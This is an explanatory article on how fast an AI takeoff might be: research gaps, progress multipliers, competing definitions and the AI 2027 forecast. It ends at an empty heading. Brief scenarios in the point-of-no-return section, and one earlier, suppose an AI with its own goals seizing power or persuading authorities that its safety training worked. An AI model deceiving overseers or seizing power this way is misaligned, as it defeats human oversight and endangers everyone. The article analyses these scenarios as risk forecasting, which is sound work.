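# Fast and slow AI takeoff, and how much research each would take

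## What is an AI takeoff, and why does its speed depend on research?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that performs at about the level of human experts to superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The speed of a takeoff is how long this transition takes, and forecasters' estimates range from days to decades. Speed matters because governments, companies and safety researchers would have to adapt during the takeoff. For example, a law that takes three years to pass would do little good in a six-month takeoff.

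Nobody has built a superintelligence, so researchers can't directly measure how long the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence would take. They can study the work it would require. People or AI systems would have to find better algorithms, run experiments and train the next system. The transition could be short if large numbers of human-level AIs can do that work themselves at high speed, but it could be long if the work gets harder faster than the AIs get better at it.

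### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. He returned to the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man".

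Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than any person. The machine it designs could then be an even better designer. Good expected this process to repeat, with ultraintelligent machines designing all the later ones, and he called the result an intelligence explosion.

Good's argument is hard to fault as far as it goes, but it doesn't include a timetable. Suppose the first such machine needs 12 months to design its successor. If every later round takes half as long as the one before (6 months, then 3, and so on), all the rounds together take no more than two years. If every round takes twice as long, because the easy improvements are made first, the fourth successor arrives after 15 years. Good's premises hold in both cases. The speed depends on how fast the design problem gets harder compared with how fast the designer gets better,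 which he did not estimate.

### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put those two quantities into a formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Katja Grace's reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises it:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of improvement, but if the difficulty also doubles, the rate stays the same.

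Grace labels this formula "true by definition", so any argument for a fast takeoff has to be about how effort and difficulty will change. Bostrom expected effort to rise first because AI near human level would attract money and people. It would rise again after a point he called crossover, when the AI would be doing most of the work of improving itself and effort would grow with its ability. He thought difficulty would probably hold steady or fall, because a single missing insight might make everything else work, a machine that reads quickly could absorb the internet, and a project could buy more hardware. He concluded that a takeoff would likely take minutes to years, but he did not rule out a slower one.

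Grace was not persuaded. In her example about crossover, Google makes its search engine 10% faster. Google's staff search for perhaps a couple of minutes a day, about 0.5% of their working hours, so the company saves 0.05% of its working time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is real but far too weak to notice. A loop becomes strong only when the product does a large share of the work of making the next one. A commenter on her guide added that easy gains, such as reading the internet, would be used up on the way to human level. That objection has held up, since developers train language models on enormous amounts of internet text long before the models match experts.

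*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) focuses its criticism on the other term of the ratio, recalcitrance, which is the difficulty of improving the system. It writes the formula as dI/dt = O/R, where I is intelligence, t is time, O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance. Suppose optimization power grows with intelligence, so that O = αI + β, where αI is the system's contribution to its own improvement and β is the contribution of outside researchers. If recalcitrance stays at a constant k, then dI/dt = (αI + β)/k, and intelligence grows exponentially. But if recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, the rate of improvement levels off at a constant, so growth becomes linear.

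If a system's effort to improve itself equals its intelligence, and difficulty is fixed at 1, the system gains 10 levels a year at level 10 and 100 a year at level 100. If difficulty also equals intelligence, it gains one level a year at both points. There is no intelligence explosion in the second case, even though the system puts in just as much effort at each level.

Benthall then argued that difficulty must rise, at least for prediction, which he considered a central part of intelligence. A system's calculations can't be more accurate than perfect or faster than its hardware allows. It can't reason its way to better starting assumptions, and it has to get better data from the outside world. The limits on accuracy and speed are weaker evidence than they seem, because they only determine where improvement must stop. A takeoff could still be very fast if present systems are far below that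 point. The dependence on outside data is a more serious obstacle.

People who expect a fast takeoff have identified the same unknown. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned of a rapid intelligence explosion, built his 2013 monograph *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* around returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a system improves when it uses its gains to improve itself. The two camps therefore agree fairly well on what they would need to know, but they lacked units to measure it. Benthall pointed out that Bostrom gave none for intelligence, effort or difficulty, and later work has mostly tried to replace these with quantities people can count.

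### The inputs to AI progress

Four things go into making AI better. Computing power, usually called "compute", comes from chips in data centres; developers use it to train new systems, run experiments and operate existing systems. Data includes text, human demonstrations and exercises with answers that a computer can check. Researchers decide what to try, write the code and interpret the results. Software is the algorithms, code and methods that earlier research produced and later research builds on. "Software progress" means gains from better algorithms, data and methods with the hardware held fixed.

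Tom Davidson, who then studied takeoff speeds for the funder Open Philanthropy, roughly estimated how much compute and software each contribute to AI progress in a September 2023 talk at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He cited estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field. The compute used to train the most powerful models had been growing about fourfold a year. Algorithms had also been improving, so that developers needed about 2.5 times less compute each year to train an equally capable model. Improvements after training, such as better prompts, fine-tuning and access to tools, added further gains. One such improvement could raise performance in a given area by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and sometimes by more than a twentyfold increase would. Counting everything, Davidson guessed that software had produced about half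 of all AI progress over the previous five years.

Effective compute combines hardware and software gains by multiplying computing power by the efficiency of the software that uses it. By Epoch's figures, computing power grows 4-fold and efficiency 2.5-fold in a year, so effective compute grows 10-fold. Benthall treated exponential growth of this kind as an explosion, but it went on for years without an explosion. A takeoff driven by research would need the growth rate itself to rise.

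That is most likely to happen in software, where gains return to the research process soonest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

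Suppose a laboratory's AI systems already do its research, and one of them finds a way to run the same AI on half as many chips. The laboratory can then run twice as many AI researchers, all of which can look for further efficiency gains. In Davidson's larger example, a tenfold gain in running efficiency would turn 30 million AI workers into 300 million. If the AI designed a better chip instead, a factory would have to make it and a builder would have to house and power it before the research went any faster. A takeoff lasting only months would therefore have to come mainly from software improvements, using chips that exist at the start or are already on their way.

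Software changes to how a finished model runs can take effect at once, but a new way of training may need a new training run, which Chan and colleagues note can take three months or more. A laboratory can partly avoid this delay by trading some of its gain in effective compute for a shorter run. In Davidson's example, a laboratory that has found a 10,000-fold improvement in software could train for one month instead of three, which would cut its compute by a factor of three but still leave a 3,333-fold gain.

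One weakness of effective compute as a measure is that it treats doing old tasks with less compute and doing new tasks at all as amounts of the same thing. Chan and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to weigh one against the other. This matters because an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not achieve what one very good researcher can.

### Measuring research and its results

Research effort can be measured in researcher-years, where one researcher-year is the work one human researcher does in a year. A team of 200 puts in 1,000 researcher-years over five years. A team of 1,000 puts in the same amount in one year, but would probably make less progress, because people duplicate each other's work and some steps can't start until others are finished.

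The research gap between two levels of AI is the number of years human researchers would need, without AI help, to get from the lower level to the higher. For example, if they would need eight years to get from AI as capable as the best researchers to superintelligence, the gap is eight years. Nobody knows how large this gap is, and much of the disagreement about takeoff is about its size.

The progress multiplier is how many times faster progress is with AI help than without it. A gap that would take eight years to cross without AI help takes one year at a steady multiplier of 8 and a month at 96. If the multiplier changes along the way, the length of the takeoff is the gap divided by the average multiplier over that time. This restates Bostrom's ratio in a form that someone could in principle check.

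A multiplier for software progress alone is easy to confuse with one for all AI progress. Davidson thought there was a real possibility that fully automated research would make software progress ten times faster. Ten years of gains would then arrive in one, which at Epoch's rate means a 10,000-fold improvement in training efficiency. But if software normally supplies half of all progress and compute keeps growing at its usual pace, a multiplier of 10 on software is a multiplier of only 5.5 on all progress (half of 10 plus half of 1). A forecast given without specifying the kind of multiplier could therefore be off by almost a factor of two.

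Labour uplift, finally, is how many times more productive AI makes researchers. With an uplift of 3, a hundred people do the work of three hundred. The company's AI does not thereby improve three times as fast, because research also needs compute, and the extra labour does not bring any. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, illustrates the difference with a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

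speed-up of research and development = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 multiplies the overall pace of research and development by about 1.77, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 3.5. The exponents are rough, and Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions and his conclusion. Still, if the exponent is anywhere below 1, then when employees report that AI has made them several times more productive, the pace of AI progress has probably risen by a good deal less.

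### The debate since 2008

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated takeoff in 2008 in blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky thought a single project could improve itself to superintelligence very quickly, while Hanson doubted that one project could so soon match the capacity of the rest of the world. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for a more gradual rise that would transform the economy before superintelligence arrived. Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, modelled the question economically, with explicit numbers for compute, software and automation. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a scenario in which automated research carries AI to superintelligence in roughly a year. METR spent 11 weeks studying research inside Anthropic and reported in November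 2026 that the company had made, in one year, about as much progress as had historically taken two, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

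## What separates a fast takeoff from a slow one?

Two forecasters can agree about every event in a takeoff and still disagree about whether it was fast, because they may measure speed differently. Bostrom measured the time between two levels of AI, Christiano looked at how fast the world economy grows, and Davidson looked at how much human work AI could take over.

### Bostrom's durations

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence takes. *Superintelligence 6* lists his categories as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one.

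On this scale, the year-long takeoff in *AI 2027* is moderate. But the terms have been used differently since 2014. Davidson, for example, calls a takeoff of under a year "very fast".

The scale is also hard to apply because its start and end are vague. An AI system might write software better than any engineer but run a project worse than a competent manager. Observers could disagree by years about when such a system reached human level, and so about how long the takeoff lasted.

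### Christiano's test

In 2018 Christiano proposed a test that avoids this problem. It uses world output, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast.

An economy that doubles in four years grows by an average of about 19% a year (1.19⁴ ≈ 2). Growth could also rise over the four years, for example from 10% to 15%, 22% and then 30%. An economy that doubles in one year grows by 100%. The International Monetary Fund expected the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). At that rate, output takes about 23 years to double.

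A "slow" takeoff would still include years of growth at about six times the present rate. It is slow only compared with a fast takeoff, in which annual growth goes from a few percent to 100% with little in between. AI was already supporting growth in 2026, mainly because companies were spending so much on the infrastructure to run it, but that effect was far smaller than the one in Christiano's test.

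Has the world economy ever had a fast takeoff by this standard? For AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), researchers looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled in four times as many. Most of their data came from the economist J. Bradford DeLong, whose estimates go back a million years. They found one apparent case and one probable one:

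- Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years. It had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, output doubled in 6,000 years, and it had probably never doubled in as few as 24,000. At the rate of growth just before this period, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. Farming began around 9000 BC.

The three centuries after 1300 came close. Output doubled during them, after failing to double in the 1,200 years before 1300. But some of this growth was a recovery, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then fallen.

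The Industrial Revolution was not a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, which requires the doubling time of world output to shrink by a factor of more than 4. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of his 2023 study, gives doubling times of 539 years in 1500, 223 in 1820, 83 in 1870 and 33 in 1913, so the doubling time shrank by a factor of between 2.4 and 2.7 at each step. For AI, Davidson's best guess was a couple of steps by a factor of 3 or 4, followed by steps slightly below 2, which would put the takeoff near the boundary between fast and slow.

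AI Impacts' result shows that a fast takeoff by this test would have a precedent, but not how likely one is. Both cases come from prehistory or close to it, where output figures are very rough, and the shortest of these doublings took a thousand years.

### Davidson's measure

Davidson wanted to measure how quickly AI's capabilities grow, separately from their effects on the economy. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about his report, he defined takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them.

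In that definition, a cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, so it includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the physical repair. Davidson weighted each task by how much people earned in total for doing it, so 20% of tasks means tasks that account for 20% of the pay. "Readily" means that it would be profitable to adapt the AI and the workplace to each other, and that organisations could finish doing so within a year if they made it a priority. Automating a task also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does it, so an AI able to do half the world's cognitive work could not automate that half if the world's chips could run only one copy.

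Davidson's interval ends when AI can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional, which is roughly the human-level AI where Bostrom's interval begins. Davidson separately guessed that superintelligence would probably follow within a year unless people chose to go slower, mainly because so many AI workers could do AI research.

His 2023 probabilities, which assume that human-level AI arrives by 2100, depend a good deal on the details:

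| Takeoff takes less than | All cognitive tasks | AI research tasks only | All cognitive tasks, if human-level AI is much easier to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | – | – |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The third column measures the time between AI being able to automate 20% of AI research and 100% of it. Takeoff looks slower by this measure because Davidson expected AI research to be easier to automate than the economy as a whole. By the time AI could do 20% of the world's cognitive work, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research and speeding up its own development. The last column shows the results if training human-level AI takes 100,000 times less computing power than his median estimate.

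These figures are Davidson's estimates from 2023, when he called them "not robust". He also believed then that AI could not yet readily automate even 1% of cognitive tasks.

### Capabilities and impact

Davidson's measure and Christiano's can give different answers because they track different kinds of takeoff. Davidson's tracks how quickly AI itself improves around human level, which he called a capabilities takeoff, while Christiano's tracks how quickly AI's effects on the world grow, which is an impact takeoff.

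If AI does what its developers intend, he weakly expected its impact to lag behind its capabilities. He guessed that capabilities would take about three years to go from 20% to 100%, but that companies and governments would need about ten to use AI for more than 95% of economic tasks. New technologies usually take decades to show up in economic growth. Workers would resist losing their jobs, and people would be reluctant to let AI make important decisions even with good evidence that it was safe.

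Physical limits also hold output back. In Davidson's economic model, an unlimited supply of AI thinking would raise world output only about fourfold until someone built more equipment or invented better technology.

AI's impact could also grow faster than its capabilities. A laboratory might keep its best AI for its own research and release it only once it was superhuman, giving the economy years of progress at once. Or rules might keep AI out of most workplaces until a system that did not share its developers' goals took power by force. In that case, AI's impact would go from almost nothing to overwhelming, even if its capabilities had improved gradually.

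### One timeline under three definitions

In a hypothetical timeline, AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2030 and 100% in January 2038. A laboratory has superintelligence six months later. Strict rules and slow adoption keep world economic growth at or below 10% a year until the end of 2039. Then the rules change, robots build factories, and output doubles during 2040.

| Definition | What it times | Result | Verdict |
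|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level AI to superintelligence | 6 months | Moderate |
| Christiano | Whether a four-year doubling of output comes before a one-year doubling | It does not: four years at 10% add only 46% | Fast |
| Davidson | AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% | 8 years | Slow, compared with his 2023 median of 3 years |

All three verdicts follow from the same events. If governments had let companies use AI more freely, and output had doubled between 2035 and 2039 as a result, Christiano's verdict would change from fast to slow, even though the AI had improved at the same pace. People who expect the same events can therefore argue for a long time about whether takeoff will be fast.

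### Losing control before output moves

Kokotajlo objected that measuring economic output can miss the event people most need to see coming, the point of no return, when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the risks from AI. He argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that the AI abilities that would speed up growth might arrive years before or after those that would bring about the point of no return.

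AI could shift political power before it speeds up the whole economy. To speed up the economy, AI has to do a great many jobs more cheaply than people do, but a political faction could benefit greatly from a single brilliant AI adviser, even one that cost a million dollars a day to run. Economic change also takes time because new products need testing, factories and customers, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI system with goals of its own might not even need a conquest. It might only have to persuade the authorities that its safety training had worked and that the critics were paranoid, especially if respected people already thought so.

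Other routes don't involve an AI seizing power. Rival states could keep their best AI secret and off the market. AI persuasion could damage public debate so badly that societies could no longer deal with the danger.

Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but on his reading of the data, world growth did not pick up noticeably until around 1850. A commenter disputed this with population figures, which are a rough guide to output in that period. The British population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% from 1500 to 1700 and 0.76% from 1700 to 1820, so growth was already accelerating during the conquests. Kokotajlo accepted that his example was weaker than he had thought, but maintained that the decisive events came before an observer could have been sure that growth had changed.

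Kokotajlo proposed defining a slow takeoff by the conditions people would face before the point of no return. By this definition, takeoff is slower to the extent that smaller failures give warning, several different kinds of AI exist, many people are worried, progress is spread over many projects, and the world has already become strange. Kokotajlo admitted that this is much harder to apply than Christiano's definition, but said he would prefer a vague definition of the right thing to an exact definition of the wrong one.

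A takeoff can be fast by either definition and slow by the other. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, AI spends years becoming more useful and more alarming, but products take so long to spread that economic growth jumps from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%. That takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's definition but fast by Christiano's test. In another scenario, a government requisitions the country's big data centres and produces a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI quickly outmanoeuvres its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, and output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff is fast by Kokotajlo's definition but slow by Christiano's test.

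Yudkowsky went further in a debate about the test (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), where he said he expected world output to stay on trend until AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought regulation would stop AI from raising output much before then. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and most of the remaining time went on bureaucracy, so designing one in an hour would change little. If he is right, the four-year doubling never happens, and no one survives to measure a one-year doubling. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, jokingly suggests that output would still work as a measure if someone could put a dollar value on what AIs build after wiping out humanity.

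Scenarios like these show that AI could become dangerous before economic output reveals it, but not that it probably would. Kokotajlo himself said his arguments were not conclusive. In 2023 Davidson estimated a chance of about 15% that AI would become able to disempower humanity while it was still adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy. This estimate is only limited reassurance, because $3 trillion was about 3% of world output, and AI could add more than that while still being far from doubling the economy in four years.

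### Steady AI progress can look like a jump

Output has another problem, even if nobody loses control of anything. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into what AI produces and what everything else produces. If the AI part starts very small, it can grow quickly for years before it visibly changes the total.

A reply to the post, apparently by Christiano himself, works through the simplest case, in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and total output is the sum of human and AI output. The table holds human output at 100 and compares AI output that triples every year with AI output that grows fivefold every year.

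| Year | AI output, tripling | Total | AI output, growing fivefold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | 0.05 | 100 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 0.3 | 100 |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 1.3 | 101 |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 7 | 107 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 33 | 133 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 167 | 267 |

If AI output triples each year, total output almost doubles over the first four years, and ordinary growth in the human part would complete the doubling. The total then doubles again in the fifth year, so the takeoff is just slow enough to pass Christiano's test. If AI output grows fivefold each year, the total rises by only a third in four years and then doubles in one, which makes the takeoff fast. AI output grows at a constant rate in both cases, with no jumps.

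So the boundary lies a little above threefold growth, and by the reply's estimate, AI's economic output was already growing faster than that. Several things could still slow the takeoff. For example, people and AI working together may produce more than the sum of what each produces alone, which would make AI's contribution visible earlier. But companies might use most of their AI for AI research, where it would speed up progress long before it mattered to the wider economy. Christiano had given a 30% chance to a fast takeoff by his own test. In the reply, this rose to 40–50%, with most of the probability on cases close to the boundary.

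### The case for keeping output

Output has the great advantage that statisticians already measure it. They have no figures for the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, and Davidson conceded that such measures risk being "made-up concepts" that come out of an economic model and match nothing in the world. He also expected world growth to stay steady or slow without AI or a comparable breakthrough, so AI would be the obvious explanation for a sudden rise. Output also tends to correlate with other things people care about, including military power and technological progress.

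Christiano argued that a dangerous AI would not arrive in an otherwise normal economy. He told Yudkowsky that if a system that could end the world could come out of nowhere, products earning $100 billion a year should be able to as well. He thought the world economy would very likely grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky replied that regulation would block most of the products but not the dangerous system. But he agreed that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the start of what Christiano predicted.

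Output is a reasonable guide to how much experience society will have had with powerful AI before superintelligence arrives, but it works poorly for a takeoff that happens through research inside a laboratory. Such a takeoff could be over in months, before the AI had changed much outside. Timing it requires comparing what AI can do at different dates, even though levels of capability are hard to define.

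### Speed and continuity

The speed of a takeoff is separate from its continuity, though people often use "slow" to mean gradual and "fast" to mean sudden. A takeoff is continuous if AI improves in many small steps, without a large jump from one system to the next. Its speed is how quickly AI improves overall. A textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA contrasts gradual improvement with a fast takeoff in which AI improves every day by as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3. But that takeoff could still be continuous if the AI improved by a tiny amount every second.

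In Davidson's model, which has no jumps, the length of a takeoff depends on how fast effective compute grows and how much more of it is needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess was 10,000 times as much. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during the takeoff, and perhaps 100-fold. Crossing the gap takes almost six years at fivefold growth and two years at 100-fold growth.

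The gap might also be much smaller. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and Davidson thought it possible that no chimpanzee could do even 20% of human cognitive tasks. If a similar difference in size separates the two levels of AI, the larger system would need only about ten times the training compute, and compute growing 100-fold a year would increase that much in six months. Even assuming perfectly continuous progress, he put the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year at about 15%.

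Yudkowsky had a different reason not to be reassured by continuity. Progress can be smooth in one quantity and abrupt in another that depends on it. His example was a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 new ones, the reaction dies out, but if they produce 1,001, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations. A very small improvement in an AI's ability to improve itself might make the same kind of difference.

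Christiano answered that somebody would already have built a weaker version. If one AI could improve itself to an overwhelming level in a day, he argued, then years earlier there would have been one that could do it in a month, and that one would have taken off first. He accepted that jumps happen in fields where few people have worked, as when Google DeepMind's large team took over computer Go from much smaller efforts. He did not expect a jump in a field where companies had invested trillions of dollars.

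Even the continuous takeoff Christiano describes is fast. In his picture, AI at some point doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research. Perhaps six months later it doubles the speed again, and three months after that it does so once more.

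## How much faster must research run in each scenario?

The length of a takeoff is the research gap divided by the average progress multiplier. Turned around, the same relation gives the speed that research has to reach:

required average progress multiplier = research gap ÷ calendar time

The table gives the required multiplier for three gaps and four lengths of takeoff.

| Research gap | Takeoff in a week | In a month | In a year | In four years |
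|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 52 | 12 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 years | 520 | 120 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 100 years | 5,200 | 1,200 | 100 | 25 |

The required speedup depends as much on the size of the gap as on the length of the takeoff. Research at 12 times its human pace would close a one-year gap in a month but take more than eight years to close a hundred-year gap. If the gap is only one year, a four-year takeoff means research is running at a quarter of its human pace, perhaps because developers are holding it back.

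The average multiplier is taken over calendar time, so slow stretches weigh heavily in it. Suppose a laboratory crosses the first half of a ten-year gap at a multiplier of 2 and the second half at 100. The first half takes two and a half years and the second takes 18 days, so the average multiplier is only about 4. A very short takeoff therefore needs fast research almost from the start. To close a ten-year gap in a month, a laboratory must make the first year's worth of progress in less than a month, which requires a multiplier above 12 before the AI has improved much.

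The gap and the multiplier also have to refer to the same kind of progress, either software progress or all AI progress. How much progress a year of human research brings also depends on whether staff and hardware are growing. AI companies have been adding researchers and chips every year, so ten years with fixed staff and hardware would bring less progress than ten years like the recent ones.

### The AI 2027 forecast

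Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimated both the gap and the multiplier for the *AI 2027* scenario. They assumed that a company would have a superhuman coder in March 2027 and would not increase its training compute after that. They then estimated how long it would take to get through four milestones:

- A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best coder, but 30 times faster. With 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many of these AIs as it has human researchers.
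- A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human researcher, including choosing experiments, with the same advantages in speed and numbers.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher as the best is above the company's median researcher. The scale is one of ratios, so if the best researcher is worth 5 median ones, this AI is worth 25 of the best, before counting its speed.
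- Superintelligence meets a similar standard at every cognitive task, compared with whole professions instead of one company's staff.

Their gaps are measured in years of work by a fixed human staff on fixed hardware, and their multipliers cover only software progress. The brackets give 80% intervals.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Gap to the next milestone | Simulated time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
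| Superhuman coder | 5 | 15% chance of none; otherwise 4 years (1.5–10) | 0.3 years (0–0.95) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3–380) | 0.3 years (0.04–56) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4–1,000,000) | 0.16 years (0.01 to over 100) |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

The median forecast for the whole sequence is about a year. The 80% interval runs from three months to more than 70 years.

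### Where the gaps come from

For the first gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. They gave a 25% chance that it would only need new training exercises, which human engineers could build in about two years. They gave the remaining 60% to cases where it would need much more computing power or a scientific advance, which would take people about five years.

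They calculated the 19-year gap by assuming that every doubling of total research, counting everything done so far, improves AI's research ability by the same factor. They put total research at about 10 years' worth (at the 2025 pace) when AI matches the company's median researcher, and guessed that people would need 5 more years to match the best one. Total research would then have grown 1.5-fold, from 10 years to 15. The next step is twice as large on a scale of ratios, so total research has to grow 1.5-fold twice more:

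15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years

The result depends heavily on the guess of 5 years. If people needed 10 years to get from the median researcher to the best, the gap would be 60 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for this guess was 1 to 25 years, which gives a gap of between 2.3 and about 390 years.

The last gap comes from a similar formula, with a jump about 1.5 times as large as the one before. The formula raises one uncertain number to the power of another, so the interval reaches a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this upper end was probably too high, though they could imagine software progress slowing dramatically if training compute never increased.

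### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about 100-fold, but people would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. They therefore considered how a company could use the faster coding to speed up research. It could concentrate its computing power on the most urgent project, which they guessed would make research 1.5 to 3 times faster. It could also run smaller experiments, catch bugs before they ruined a result, and test more things at once. Multiplying their guesses gave an overall research speedup of 5.8 times, which they lowered to 5.

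The same method gave 417 for a superhuman AI researcher. They rejected this because it felt too high, and used two other methods.

The first method starts by assuming that every researcher works 30 times faster, which leaves only a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of work. Based on an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, adjusted because work at leading companies needs more computing power, the estimate is that this would cut progress per hour of work to 22% of normal. Research overall would then go about 7 times faster (30 × 0.22). The method's formula actually gives 26%, which would make it almost 8 times faster, but that difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the guesses that follow. The method then multiplies by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best, and by roughly a half for the blind spots that copies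 of one AI would share, for a total speedup of 26 times.

The second method uses a survey of five current and former employees of leading AI companies, who estimated how fast AI would progress if a company had 30 copies of each employee, all working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average to convert it from all progress to software progress, then multiplied by 2.5 to account for quality. The result was roughly the same as the first method's.

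The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods use the same factor of 2.5. That factor and the multiplier of 250 come from a survey of eight of the forecasters' friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Respondents thought that a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress 3.25 times as fast as one staffed by median researchers, counting only the researchers' judgement about experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best human, which gives a factor of 3.25², or about 10. For superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed a further factor of 8.

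### How long each step takes

In the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher, the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. Suppose it rises exponentially as the laboratory works through the 19 years of progress, so that each year of progress raises it by about 13%. The time for each small piece of progress is the size of that piece divided by the multiplier at that point. Adding these times up gives:

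time = 19 ÷ (25 × ln 10) × 0.9 ≈ 0.3 years

The calculation uses the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, because the multiplier grows tenfold. The 0.9 is 1 − 25/250. The step takes about three and a half months, at an average multiplier of 64. The first half of the progress takes almost 12 weeks and the second half less than 4.

The same calculation gives 13 days for a gap of 2.3 years and almost six years for a gap of 380 years. The upper end of Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation is longer still, at 56 years. If the multiplier stayed at 25 instead of rising, the 19-year gap would take nine months and the 380-year gap would take 15 years.

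The median gaps from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence add up to 114 years. Closing that gap in a week would take an average multiplier of about 5,900, almost three times what Kokotajlo and Lifland expected from superintelligence. Closing it in a month would take a multiplier of about 1,400, in a year 114, and in four years 29. If they are right about the gap, a one-week takeoff is not feasible, while a four-year takeoff needs a multiplier only slightly above the one they expected at the start. Whether the takeoff lasts months or years depends mostly on whether the multiplier keeps rising.

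Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, given the same milestones, put the gap between a superhuman AI researcher and a superintelligent one at 11.5 years of research rather than 19. They expected crossing it to take a year, which implies an average research speed multiplier of about 12 rather than 64.

The published intervals also omit a large source of uncertainty, because the simulation treats the multipliers as known. If every multiplier were half as large, each step would take twice as long. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, and published a newer model.

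### The case for a large gap

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that the slightly weaker AI that comes before an extremely intelligent one would already transform the world. If so, getting from the first AI that has a large effect on the world to superintelligence will take a lot of research, and people will see the results as it proceeds.

Part of his argument was about money. In a passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano reproduce, he considered a project that could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world. He reasoned that six months earlier, someone could almost certainly have profited by spending half as much on a system that would only transform the world. Investors would be unlikely to pass up that opportunity.

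Humans and chimpanzees seem to be a counterexample, since a modest change in the brain produced science and industry. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness. When a process selects for one thing, other abilities can change abruptly as a side effect. AI developers try to make their systems useful, so he expected usefulness to rise more steadily.

### The case for a small gap

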